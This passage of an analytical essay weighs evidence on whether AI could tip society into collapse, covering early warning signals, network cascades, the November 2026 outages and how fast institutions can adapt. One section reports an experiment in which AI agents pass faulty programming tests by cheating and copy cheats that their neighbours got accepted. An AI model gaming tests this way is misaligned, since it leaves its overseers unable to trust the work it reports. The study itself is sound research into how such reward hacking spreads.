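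To check whether the rises could be chance, they made 1,000 randomised versions of each record, which kept its mix of fast and slow fluctuations but scrambled their timing. When they combined the results across periods, they found that random data of this kind would produce such consistent rises about once in 260 tries (p = 0.0038). The result held when they changed the window length and the method of removing the trend.

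Signs of slowing preceded four of the five transformations. Climate alone does not explain the slumps, because earlier years that were as bad for maize, or worse, had passed without a slump. In one case, construction declined before the drought began.

The last transformation was the exception. Building dropped sharply around 1217, and the signals were erratic over the following decades. By the end of the century, all the remaining farmers had left the Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes, including a severe climatic downturn, but they accept that the record may have been too short and noisy to show a signal. Most of the earlier transformations were reorganisations, in which people changed where they lived, what they built and how they worshipped. Slowing therefore came before changes that might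 not count as collapse on the adaptive conception, but it did not come before the farmers left the region.

Tree-cutting is also an indirect measure. The researchers theorize that people's acceptance of their established way of life loses resilience. Nobody can survey people who lived a thousand years ago, so the study assumes that insecurity, unrest and doubts about the future affected how much they built. Autocorrelation might also have risen because people increasingly repeated what they had done the year before. Scheffer and colleagues answer that habit would not also have made building more variable. Archaeologists have separately found increasing violence towards the end of three of the periods, which fits growing fragility.

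Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, compared two regions of the Southwest that changed in the 1200s. Around Zuni, people moved within a generation from scattered small buildings into planned towns of up to 1,500 rooms. At Mesa Verde, in the Four Corners area, probably more than 25,000 people left and never returned to live there year-round. Settlements had become more unequal in size before both changes. Plaza size, which the researchers used as a sign of the scale of religious and political institutions, became much more varied only at Mesa Verde. They suggest that inclusive institutions helped Zuni manage the change, while rival factions made matters worse at Mesa Verde.

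The two studies reach different conclusions about whether there was a warning before the final departure, but they measured different things. Spielmann and colleagues compared settlements with one another at intervals of about 50 years, which are too long for a test of autocorrelation. Variance among settlements can also rise simply because people are crowding into a few of them. Rising variance preceded both a peaceful reorganisation and an abandonment, so it could not have been used to predict which would happen. Plaza sizes distinguished the two, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

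### The prosecutor's fallacy

All the Pueblo periods in these studies ended in a transformation, so there is no lasting period to compare them with. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) illustrate the problem this creates with a Californian criminal case. An expert witness had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. In a city of millions, several people might match, and most of them would be innocent. The fallacy is to mistake the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Similarly, a signal that precedes most collapses may also appear in many societies that never collapse.

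Boettiger and Hastings also show that choosing only collapsed cases can create the signal. They simulated populations that die out if they fall below a threshold, and kept conditions constant so that nothing weakened them. Still, 266 populations collapsed by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in their records than in the simulations as a whole.

A healthy population far below its normal size tends to recover, so those that reach the threshold for collapse usually do so through a quick run of losses. During such a run, the population sizes are similar to each other and far from the average. This raises both autocorrelation and variance, even though the population's resilience has not changed.

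The randomised Pueblo records do not remove this bias, because they show how often chance produces such signals in an ordinary record, not in one chosen because it ended in collapse. The bias weakens the Pueblo result but does not fully account for it, because a quick run of bad luck is a poor explanation for signals that rose over decades.

Starting from a warning signal and checking whether collapse follows is a better test than looking back from known collapses. The University of Maryland's *New Research By Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs* describes a study, led by the anthropologist Sean Downey, of radiocarbon dates from Neolithic Europe, where populations boomed and then collapsed after farming arrived. The team found warning signals before the collapses. It then used them to predict which communities would collapse, and reported remarkable accuracy, according to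 *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016). The test would be weak, however, if nearly all the communities collapsed.

Experiments are better still because researchers can follow every case, whatever its outcome. In Wisconsin, ecologists gradually added predatory fish to one lake and used a neighbouring lake as a control. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the food web shifted, according to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. Laboratory populations of yeast and bacteria have also recovered more slowly from disturbances before collapsing.

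Warning signals have a mixed record outside experiments. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found that most signals performed well in the majority of the case studies they reviewed. But a review can be subject to the prosecutor's fallacy if researchers chose many of the cases because a shift had occurred. Judging by its title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found the signals less useful in lakes, the classic example of a system with thresholds.

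### Shifts without slowing, and slowing without shifts

Even perfect data would not make the signal reliable, because slowing and sudden shifts can each occur without the other. A large enough shock can push a system out of its basin at any time, possibly without any warning in the system's earlier behaviour. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes other shifts without slowing, including some in which variance falls as the system approaches the threshold. The signal may also appear in only one part of a system. In one model of a fish-like population with juveniles, adults and predators, a warning appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the disturbances affected juveniles alone.

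Titus and colleagues modelled a species losing territory to a competitor and found that recovery can speed up before a collapse. The species' basin of attraction became narrower and steeper, so the population returned faster from small disturbances even as the distance to the edge shrank. In the first section's terms, engineering resilience rose while ecological resilience fell. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, yet all 5,000 simulated populations died out.

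Slowing without a threshold is just as easy to produce. The first section's smooth model recovers at a constant rate of 1, but a small change makes the rate vary:

dx/dt = k(1 − p − x)

If k falls from 2 to 0.86, perhaps because a government has cut its repair budget, autocorrelation and variance rise exactly as in the first three rows of the table. But this society still has no threshold. Slowing is therefore evidence that engineering resilience has fallen, but it doesn't show whether a threshold lies ahead. Boettiger and colleagues argue that researchers must establish the mechanism of a possible shift before using slowing as a warning of it.

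Some systems flicker, meaning they jump back and forth between two states before settling in the new one. Sediments show that one lake switched between clear and cloudy water years before it stayed cloudy. In a society, flickering would be a more informative warning sign than slowing because it would suggest that a second state exists, but by then the first state would already be close to failing.

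### Stock markets and national crises

Stock markets have the long, frequent records that most social research lacks. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined three American and two European share indices before major crashes, including the Dow Jones crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They found no critical slowing down before the crashes, but variance rose strongly. They infer that the shocks had grown while the market's recovery rate stayed much the same.

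Rising variance might still be a useful alarm. In 115 years of Dow data, it gave 16 alarms, of which nine preceded a crash or a smaller crisis and seven were false. An alarm preceded every major crash. But the nine include one that began more than three years before the 1929 crash and another that began more than four years before the 2000 crash, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that a crash is near.

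In *Candidacy and Trigger*, Sestak (2026) looked for slowing before national crises. The study compared 29 crises, as varied as Mexico's 1994 currency crisis and the end of the Soviet Union, with 60 periods in 12 stable countries. Inequality did not become more variable or more autocorrelated before the crises. This is weak evidence against slowing, because the windows covered ten years of annual data, which is too little to measure autocorrelation well, and a loss of resilience may not show up in inequality.

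A statistical model that used other information (market prices, debt, health, inequality and the quality of government) distinguished the two groups much better. When a crisis case was paired with a stable one, the model gave the crisis case the higher risk score about 91% of the time. Much of the difference was visible ten years ahead. Sestak concludes that long-standing weaknesses show which countries are at risk, while outside shocks determine when a crisis comes.

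That picture resembles the accumulative hypothesis in that society is already weak when a trigger arrives, but it does not require a threshold. The comparison is also an easy test in one respect, because any model should find differences between countries in crisis and countries chosen for their stability. Sestak has published a list of the countries most and least at risk, and events between 2026 and 2036 will test it without the benefit of hindsight.

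### Ten beehives

A study of honey bees shows how a real signal can fail to predict a collapse. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used data from ten hives in northern Italy. Beekeepers treated five of them against a parasitic mite. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November 2018.

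Mathematical models of bee colonies do show slowing before collapse, so the researchers had good reason to expect a signal. Variance and autocorrelation did often rise in the hives that collapsed, but they rose in healthy hives too. The researchers scored each indicator by how often it ranked a failing hive above a healthy one, so that guessing would score 0.5:

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
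|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A falling average temperature was the best indicator, but even that made a poor alarm. With daily averages, the alarm threshold that the researchers derived from the scores missed two of the four collapses and gave false alarms in all six surviving hives. With the more frequent readings, the alarm went off in all ten hives, so it could not distinguish the colonies that would collapse from those that would survive.

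Ten hives are too few to estimate error rates precisely, and hive temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength because it often stayed steady while the number of bees fell. More data might not have helped in time, because the signals in the researchers' simulations became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of measurement, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

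### What an alarm is worth

Proverbio and colleagues point out that the value of an alarm depends on how common collapse is, as well as on the signal's error rates. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 societies, 20 (2%) will collapse within some period. A signal that detects 80% of those collapses and gives a false alarm for 20% of the other societies would raise 212 alarms, of which 16 would be correct.

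| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will collapse | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Will not collapse | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 alarms, about 8%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 20% to about 1.6%.

An alarm still raises the risk of collapse from 2% to about 8%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.5%. A precaution certain to prevent the collapse would be worth taking after every alarm, on average, if it cost less than about 8% of the damage a collapse would do. Storing food or fuel might be cheap enough, but suspending a whole industry might not be.

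A second signal with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first signal's errors. If both signals gave an alarm, the risk would be about 25%. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are not such a pair, because the same fall in k can produce both, and so can the same quirk in the data.

### Watching a society with no past collapses

The error rates in that example were invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a modern society. Estimating them would take data on many comparable societies, some of which collapsed while relying on AI and some of which did not. There are no such collapses to study. Error rates from Pueblo villages, share prices and beehives cannot be used instead, because these differ too much from a modern state.

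There is also no agreed level at which a rising signal should cause alarm. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, a study of two bird species, makes this point about conservation. Unlike researchers looking back at a crash, a wildlife manager has to act without knowing whether one is coming, and so would a government.

Sobkowicz cautions that observing a social system changes it. People can read a warning of collapse and react to it, which makes the warning hard to check. If a government responds and no collapse follows, the warning may have been false or the response may have worked. A published warning could also cause the trouble it predicts, as when predicting a bank's failure starts a run on it.

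Monitoring is more promising for parts of society that fail often and exist in large numbers, such as hospitals, local power networks and payment systems. Researchers could measure how long each takes to recover from small faults, then count how often those that slowed down later failed badly. This would give error rates for slowing recovery as a warning sign in each kind of system, but not for the collapse of a whole society, which also depends on how failures spread between its parts.

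Faster recovery would not prove that a system was safe either. The hospital network in the first section recovered faster from ordinary outages but could no longer get through a long one.

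## How failures spread between connected parts of society

The accumulative hypothesis depends on failures spreading from one subsystem to another. In a cascade, the second of Kasirzadeh's four stages, one part fails and then the parts that depend on it fail too. For simple models, physicists have worked out when a cascade dies away and when it destroys everything. The outcome depends largely on how tightly the parts are connected.

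### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity. In the model, each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. Stations also have random links to other stations, and computers to other computers. Anything cut off from the main cluster of its own network stops working, and nothing is repaired.

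Suppose there are 1,000 stations and 1,000 computers, with an average of four links each, and a storm destroys 400 stations.

1. The 400 computers that relied on those stations lose power, which leaves 600 working pairs.
2. The gaps in the grid cut off 73 more stations. Their computers fail, and 527 pairs remain.
3. The computer network now has gaps too, which cut off 93 more computers. Their stations fail, and 434 pairs remain.
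4. The grid has lost more stations, so it breaks up further and the next round begins.

The number of working pairs keeps falling, to 391, then 364, then 343. The losses shrink to about 14 pairs a step, and an observer might think the cascade was ending. Then the losses grow again, and after about 15 steps no working pairs are left. If the storm had destroyed 350 stations, the cascade would have stopped with about 460 pairs still working. These figures come from the paper's equations, which are exact only for very large networks.

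The same equations show how much the mutual dependence matters:

| Share of nodes removed | Still working in a single network | Still working in a dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks smoothly as nodes are removed and reaches zero when 75% are gone. A pair of connected networks still has 31% of its nodes working when removals reach about 39%, and then it collapses abruptly.

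The model therefore has a threshold, but not the hidden decline that the accumulative hypothesis describes. Just before the pair collapses, more than two-thirds of it has already stopped working, which would be obvious. The model also leaves out repair, so it can't show whether a collapse would be permanent.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that two networks that depend on each other are more fragile if they have hubs, which are nodes with far more links than the rest. A single network with hubs withstands random damage well, because most failures hit minor nodes. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does.

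### Looser ties

Some real power stations can run without a computer network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let the share of dependent nodes vary. Suppose every computer needs a power station but only some stations need a computer. With four links per node, their equations give these results:

| Share of stations that need a computer | Share of stations removed when the computer network fails | How it fails |
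|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | Smoothly |
| 10% | 58% | Smoothly |
| 20% | 55% | Smoothly |
| 60% | 44% | Abruptly, with 21% of computers still working |
| 100% | 39% | Abruptly, with 31% of computers still working |

The collapse changes from smooth to abrupt when about 21% of stations need a computer. Below that level, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, so a cascade alone does not show that a system has a threshold.

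Geography may remove this safe range. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) simulated two networks, each a grid in which nodes connect only to their neighbours. Any dependence between the two networks made the collapse abrupt.

Engineers could in principle count how many nodes in power and computing networks depend on each other. It is much harder to say what the nodes would be in a parliament or a labour market, or what it would mean for one to lose its link to the main cluster. The models show that tight dependence can turn gradual damage into sudden collapse, but they don't show that society's subsystems depend on each other that tightly.

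### Whether AI tightens the ties

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that because many industries use AI, it can spread environmental harm from one to another. They mean harm from how AI changes farming, oil production or waste management, rather than from the electricity and water it uses. Feedbacks could then make the harm worse and perhaps irreversible. One is the rebound effect, in which a more efficient process becomes cheaper and people use it so much more that the savings disappear.

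The study identifies ways harm could spread but does not measure how much harm spreads through them. It draws on a review of other work and six interviews, two for each industry. Schön and colleagues present the interviews as illustrations rather than evidence of how common the effects are.

They also point out that a few leading models dominate the field. Organisations that rely on the same model can all fail at once, whereas in a cascade one organisation's failure causes the next. Suppose 20 banks each use an AI system that fails on one day in a hundred. If the systems are independent, half the banks will almost never fail on the same day. If all 20 use the same model, they all fail together about once every hundred days. An inspector who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference, because each bank fails equally often in both cases. If the banks were split evenly among four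 independent models, at least half would fail together only about once every four and a half years.

UK Finance, a trade body for British banks, notes that trouble at a shared provider, possibly an AI company, could disrupt many firms at once. In a speech published by the Bank of England, Liz Oakes described how a technical failure could become a financial one. A bank that cannot make payments may miss a margin call, which is a demand for more security against a loan or trade. Customers who lose confidence may withdraw their money, leaving the bank less able to survive the next shock.

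Financial ties can also spread failures. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, so trouble at either company hurts both. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies.

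In the months before the report, investors repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings, energy prices rose, and France's borrowing costs went up. The Bank found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. This is some evidence against very tight ties between markets, but none of these shocks was extreme, and the Bank's main concern is that several weak points might fail at once. The Bank also observes that rising debt has left governments less able to respond to future shocks. That fits the accumulative hypothesis, although AI is not the main reason for the debt.

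### Cheating among AI agents

AI systems that work together can also pass on bad behaviour. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 AI agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking a rule against cheating. In each round, it could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest.

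Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the overall share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the final share was 12%.

The gap between 44% and 2% may exaggerate the neighbours' influence. If cheating was easier in some networks than in others, agents in those networks would have been more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours who cheated. But a separate experiment changed only the record of teammates' work that agents could see. Adding one cheat that the system had accepted to that record raised cheating by the same model from 44% to 96%.

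Catching cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Vaid's networks are good evidence that misconduct can spread between agents, but poor evidence that the change lasts. When the networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the agents ran on the same model, so they shared the same weakness. A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore contain the spread, but Vaid did not test mixed networks.

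### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 looked to many people like a cascade. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on 16 November. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported problems on 17 November.

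*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by attackers. AI played an indirect part in the NSA's outage, in which some systems reportedly failed to restart after staff patched the PHP flaws. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

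Recovery took hours or days. Microsoft's email was down for almost 24 hours, but no messages were lost, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Sources told CBS News that an update had crashed the air traffic control network. Flights resumed after four to five hours, but airlines needed longer to get planes and passengers back into place, and officials did not expect normal schedules until the end of 15 November, two days after the stop.

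These events are modest evidence against the idea that modern subsystems are so tightly connected that one large failure brings down the rest. Microsoft's outage affected 74 countries, but there is no sign that it grounded the planes or stopped the payments. However, this was a mild test, because the worst failures lasted about a day. Hurried patching could also make unrelated systems fail in the same week, much as a fault in a shared AI model could.

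Microsoft's own network suffered a cascading failure on 12 November. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect that made servers freeze under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the servers that handled email, and North American use was at its peak. The network could normally have coped with all three at once. As servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which then froze too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that nearly 14% of capacity was out of service beforehand and that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding within two hours.

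A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 servers share a fixed amount of work equally, which keeps each one 70% busy, and a defect freezes any server that is more than 85% busy. If four fail, the others become 73% busy and keep working. Now suppose 14 servers are already out of service. The remaining 86 are 81% busy and still work, but if four more fail, the load on the rest rises just above 85% and they all freeze. Under the accumulative hypothesis, earlier damage can likewise leave a society open to collapse from a loss that would normally be harmless.

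Restoring those four servers would not undo the failure, because waiting traffic would overwhelm each server as it restarted, as happened at Microsoft. Engineers would have to bring back at least 83 servers together or hold back some of the traffic. This is hysteresis on a small scale, but the damage at Microsoft was not permanent because its engineers could still write and install a fix.

### How to stop a cascade

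A buffer is a reserve, such as a hospital's store of diesel, that keeps something running while its supplier is down. It works only if the supplier recovers before the reserve runs out. A hospital with three days of diesel can run without the grid through a one-day blackout but not a week-long one, so dependence on a supplier grows with the length of the failure.

In the model of power stations and computers, suppose 60% of stations need a computer, but two-thirds of those have reserves that let them run without one for a day. On the first day, only 20% of stations depend on a computer to keep running. If a storm has destroyed half of all stations, about a fifth of the computers keep working that day. When the reserves run out, the full 60% of stations are dependent, and the same damage brings down every computer.

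Substitutes protect against longer failures, because a customer with a second supplier does not have to wait for the first to recover. *Percolation on interacting networks with feedback-dependency links* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2013) models two networks joined both by links that a node cannot function without and by extra links that supplement its connections within its own network. Adding more of the extra links made the pair more robust however strong the dependence was, but did not always prevent an abrupt collapse. A substitute fails if it has the same fault as the thing it replaces, as Microsoft's other servers did, or if it lacks the capacity for the extra demand.

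Manual work is often the last resort. It avoids faults in the technology, but it is slow and needs people who still know how to do the job. Suppose an office receives 1,000 payments a day to process, and its staff can do only 200 by hand. After a five-day computer outage, it has a backlog of 4,000. If its computers can handle at most 1,200 a day, the office needs another 20 days to catch up. People waiting for their payments may run out of money in the meantime, so the failure can spread even if manual work keeps the office open.

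Sometimes the safest way to contain a failure is to suspend a service. The FAA ordered its ground stop out of caution, according to AP's *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog* (2026). It accepted two days of disruption rather than let planes take off during a communications failure. Suspending a service is riskier when many others need it constantly. UK Finance warns that shutting down a shared provider to protect it could itself disrupt many firms.

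## Whether AI changes faster than institutions can adapt

Buffers and manual work give people time during a cascade, but that time helps only if they can use it to repair or reorganise. Institutions also need time they can use to adapt to slower changes. An institution might be able to adjust to any level of AI, given enough time, and still fail because AI arrived too quickly. This would be rate-induced tipping, which the first section's model cannot represent because its basin does not move.

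### A stable state that moves

A model by Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, has a moving basin. They wrote it with the climate in mind, but it is simple enough to apply to an institution:

dx/dt = (x + c)² − m

Here c is an outside condition, such as the abilities of the AI systems that an institution has to deal with. The institution's way of working is x, a position on an arbitrary scale, and m is a positive constant. For any fixed c there is a stable state at x = −c − √m and a basin edge at x = −c + √m. As c rises, both move down the scale, and the institution has to follow them. The squared term is never negative, so x can never fall faster than m, the institution's top speed of adaptation.

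Suppose c rises at a steady speed r. Writing y for x + c, the institution's position relative to the moving basin, gives:

dy/dt = y² − m + r

In an example with m = 1, the stable state is at y = −1 and the edge is at 1 when nothing outside changes. If r = 0.5, the right-hand side is zero at −0.71 and 0.71, and the institution settles at −0.71, following the change at a constant lag of 0.29. If r = 1.2, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² + 0.2, which is always positive, so the institution can't settle at any lag. Starting from −1, it passes the edge at 1 after about 5.1 units of time, and y then grows without limit.

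Yet a stable state exists at every value of c, with a basin as wide as before. Someone who tested each level of c separately, letting the institution settle each time, would find all of them safe.

Change slower than the critical speed still reduces the institution's margin for shocks, as accumulated stress does in the first section's model. The shock needed to push the institution over the edge is 2 when nothing is changing, 1.41 at r = 0.5 and 0.63 at r = 0.9. The accumulative hypothesis could therefore work through speed as well as damage. Shocks also lower the critical speed, which Ashwin and colleagues show is m − y² for a system that starts between the midpoint of its basin and the edge. An institution that a crisis has pushed to y = 0.6 can follow change only up to a speed of 0.64.

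How long the change lasts also matters. If c rises at 1.2 for four units of time and then stops, the institution is still inside its basin and returns to the stable state. In this model, a brief burst of progress above the critical speed would therefore do no lasting harm.

Ashwin and colleagues also describe a system that tips even though it has only one stable state, to which it always eventually returns. Change that is too fast can therefore cause a sudden but temporary breakdown.

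### Institutions that help one another adapt

Vasconcelos and colleagues extend the idea to networks. Each member of their model network has conditions that suit it best, and it can gradually shift these towards the conditions it faces. If the gap between the two grows too wide, the member fails. How fast it can shift depends on how many other members it is linked to and how well they are doing.

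In a simplified version, a member with four healthy partners can keep up with change at speeds up to 1, and each missing partner lowers that limit by 0.25. If conditions change at a speed of 0.7, a member with only two partners fails because its limit is 0.5. A member with four partners copes at first but fails if two of them do. In simulations by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the least connected members also failed first, and the well connected followed as they lost partners. In 30 simulated networks of 1,000 members each, every member failed when change was faster than a critical speed. In a narrow range below that speed, some networks collapsed and others survived.

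If institutions behave like this, a large teaching hospital's survival after the small clinics around it have closed is little evidence that it can withstand the pace of change. In the model, however, links only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that links might sometimes also pass on shocks faster, as in the models of power stations and computers, and the best connected members could then fail sooner.

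Their social examples include cities that lose jobs to automation faster than workers can learn new skills, and governments with fixed terms of office that face rapidly shifting opinion online. Another is AI, whose development they say outpaces regulators and the rest of society "by many orders of magnitude", though they give no measurements to support this. The examples illustrate where rate-induced tipping might occur, but are not tests of whether it does.

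### How fast AI improves and spreads

The speed of AI progress is easiest to measure in capabilities. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169. The index has risen faster since late 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A pseudonymous writer estimates in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of increase about doubled then, and was roughly constant within each period. That looks more like a single increase in speed than continual acceleration, although the November record was above the trend.

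Costs are falling even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. The computing capacity that companies add each quarter is also growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Use at work has grown more slowly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. But frequent use may be growing quickly, since Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has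 more than doubled.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate how much AI changes the work itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI should be able to complete, extrapolating from benchmarks, with the length of those it completes inside OpenAI and Google. When AI had to succeed four times out of five, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The companies that make AI should be the quickest to put it to work, so the gap is good evidence that rising test scores overstate how fast conditions are changing for a hospital or a court.

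### How fast rules follow

Governments take anything from days to years to respond. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The law came into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied in February 2025, nearly four years after the proposal. If costs fell at Roodman's rate for three years, a given level of performance would become about 2,000 times cheaper. The Act was less out of date than this suggests, because ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations and legislators added rules for general-purpose models.

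California moved faster with its law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect about a year after its introduction in January 2025, although the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. There is still no comparable federal law. The states have led AI regulation so far, and Washington is debating whether to override them (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

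Less formal measures can be much faster. Reuters reports that six companies that work on AI have agreed to carry out a White House accord by hiring outside auditors by the end of December 2026, three months after the accord was signed. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline may face little more than embarrassment. Governments can also act in an emergency. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026).

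An institution can make some changes much faster than others, so it has no single speed of adaptation to compare with AI's. A government that can withdraw a model within days may need years to decide who is liable when a model harms someone. Much adaptation also happens without new laws, as when a bank changes how it checks a customer's identity or a school changes its exams.

### Whether slow adoption gives enough time

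Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have time to adapt because people and organisations will set the pace at which AI's effects arrive. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. A better model can appear suddenly, but people then have to find uses for it, earn the trust of customers and regulators, and reorganise their work. Electric motors brought large gains in productivity only after factory owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because people demand more evidence there. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

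The figures for business use and the gap that Naam reports fit this argument, at least so far. The main counterargument is that future AI may remove the limits on its own spread. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, eventually producing models so capable that present estimates of what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Such systems might also redesign the workplaces that adopt them. Evidence about how today's tools spread can neither support this possibility nor rule it out.

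Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that every new technology, not just AI, starts with a shock, because destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. Laws, norms and treaties then absorb the shock, and the technology usually turns out to be beneficial. Nuclear bombs, for example, came about a decade before civilian nuclear electricity, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. Gabe and Shimi believe society has lost the ability to absorb such shocks in recent decades, partly because technology has accelerated and partly because institutions have become weaker and more rigid.

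In Ashwin and colleagues' model, acceleration raises r and institutional decline lowers m. If m drops from 1 to 0.4, an institution that could follow change at a speed of 0.5 no longer can. But Gabe and Shimi date the acceleration to around 1850 and the loss of the ability to absorb change to the last few decades. That timing makes sense only if the speed passed a critical value recently or institutional decline was the main cause, and each explanation needs its own evidence.

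The nuclear example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after Hiroshima, and that was soon enough, partly because building a bomb required rare materials and a state's budget. But institutions may not have 25 years to respond to AI that gets 13 times cheaper every year.

Much of the disagreement is about who sets the pace of change. In the models, c is an outside condition that the institution cannot influence. But a hospital that chooses when to adopt an AI system can slow down when its staff are struggling, and this balancing feedback makes rate-induced tipping less likely. The hospital cannot, however, decide when criminals adopt AI. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, a freely downloadable model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security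 fixes that had not yet reached users. The same approach did not work on Chrome. Where such attacks succeed, people have to install fixes faster whether or not they use AI themselves. Similarly, a firm whose rivals have automated may have to adapt faster to compete.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for uses of AI that an institution controls and weakest for attacks and competition from outside. Some of those pressures could arrive almost as fast as AI capabilities spread, while the institution's reforms still take years.

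### Whether the speed can be lowered

If institutions cannot adapt faster, developers could slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

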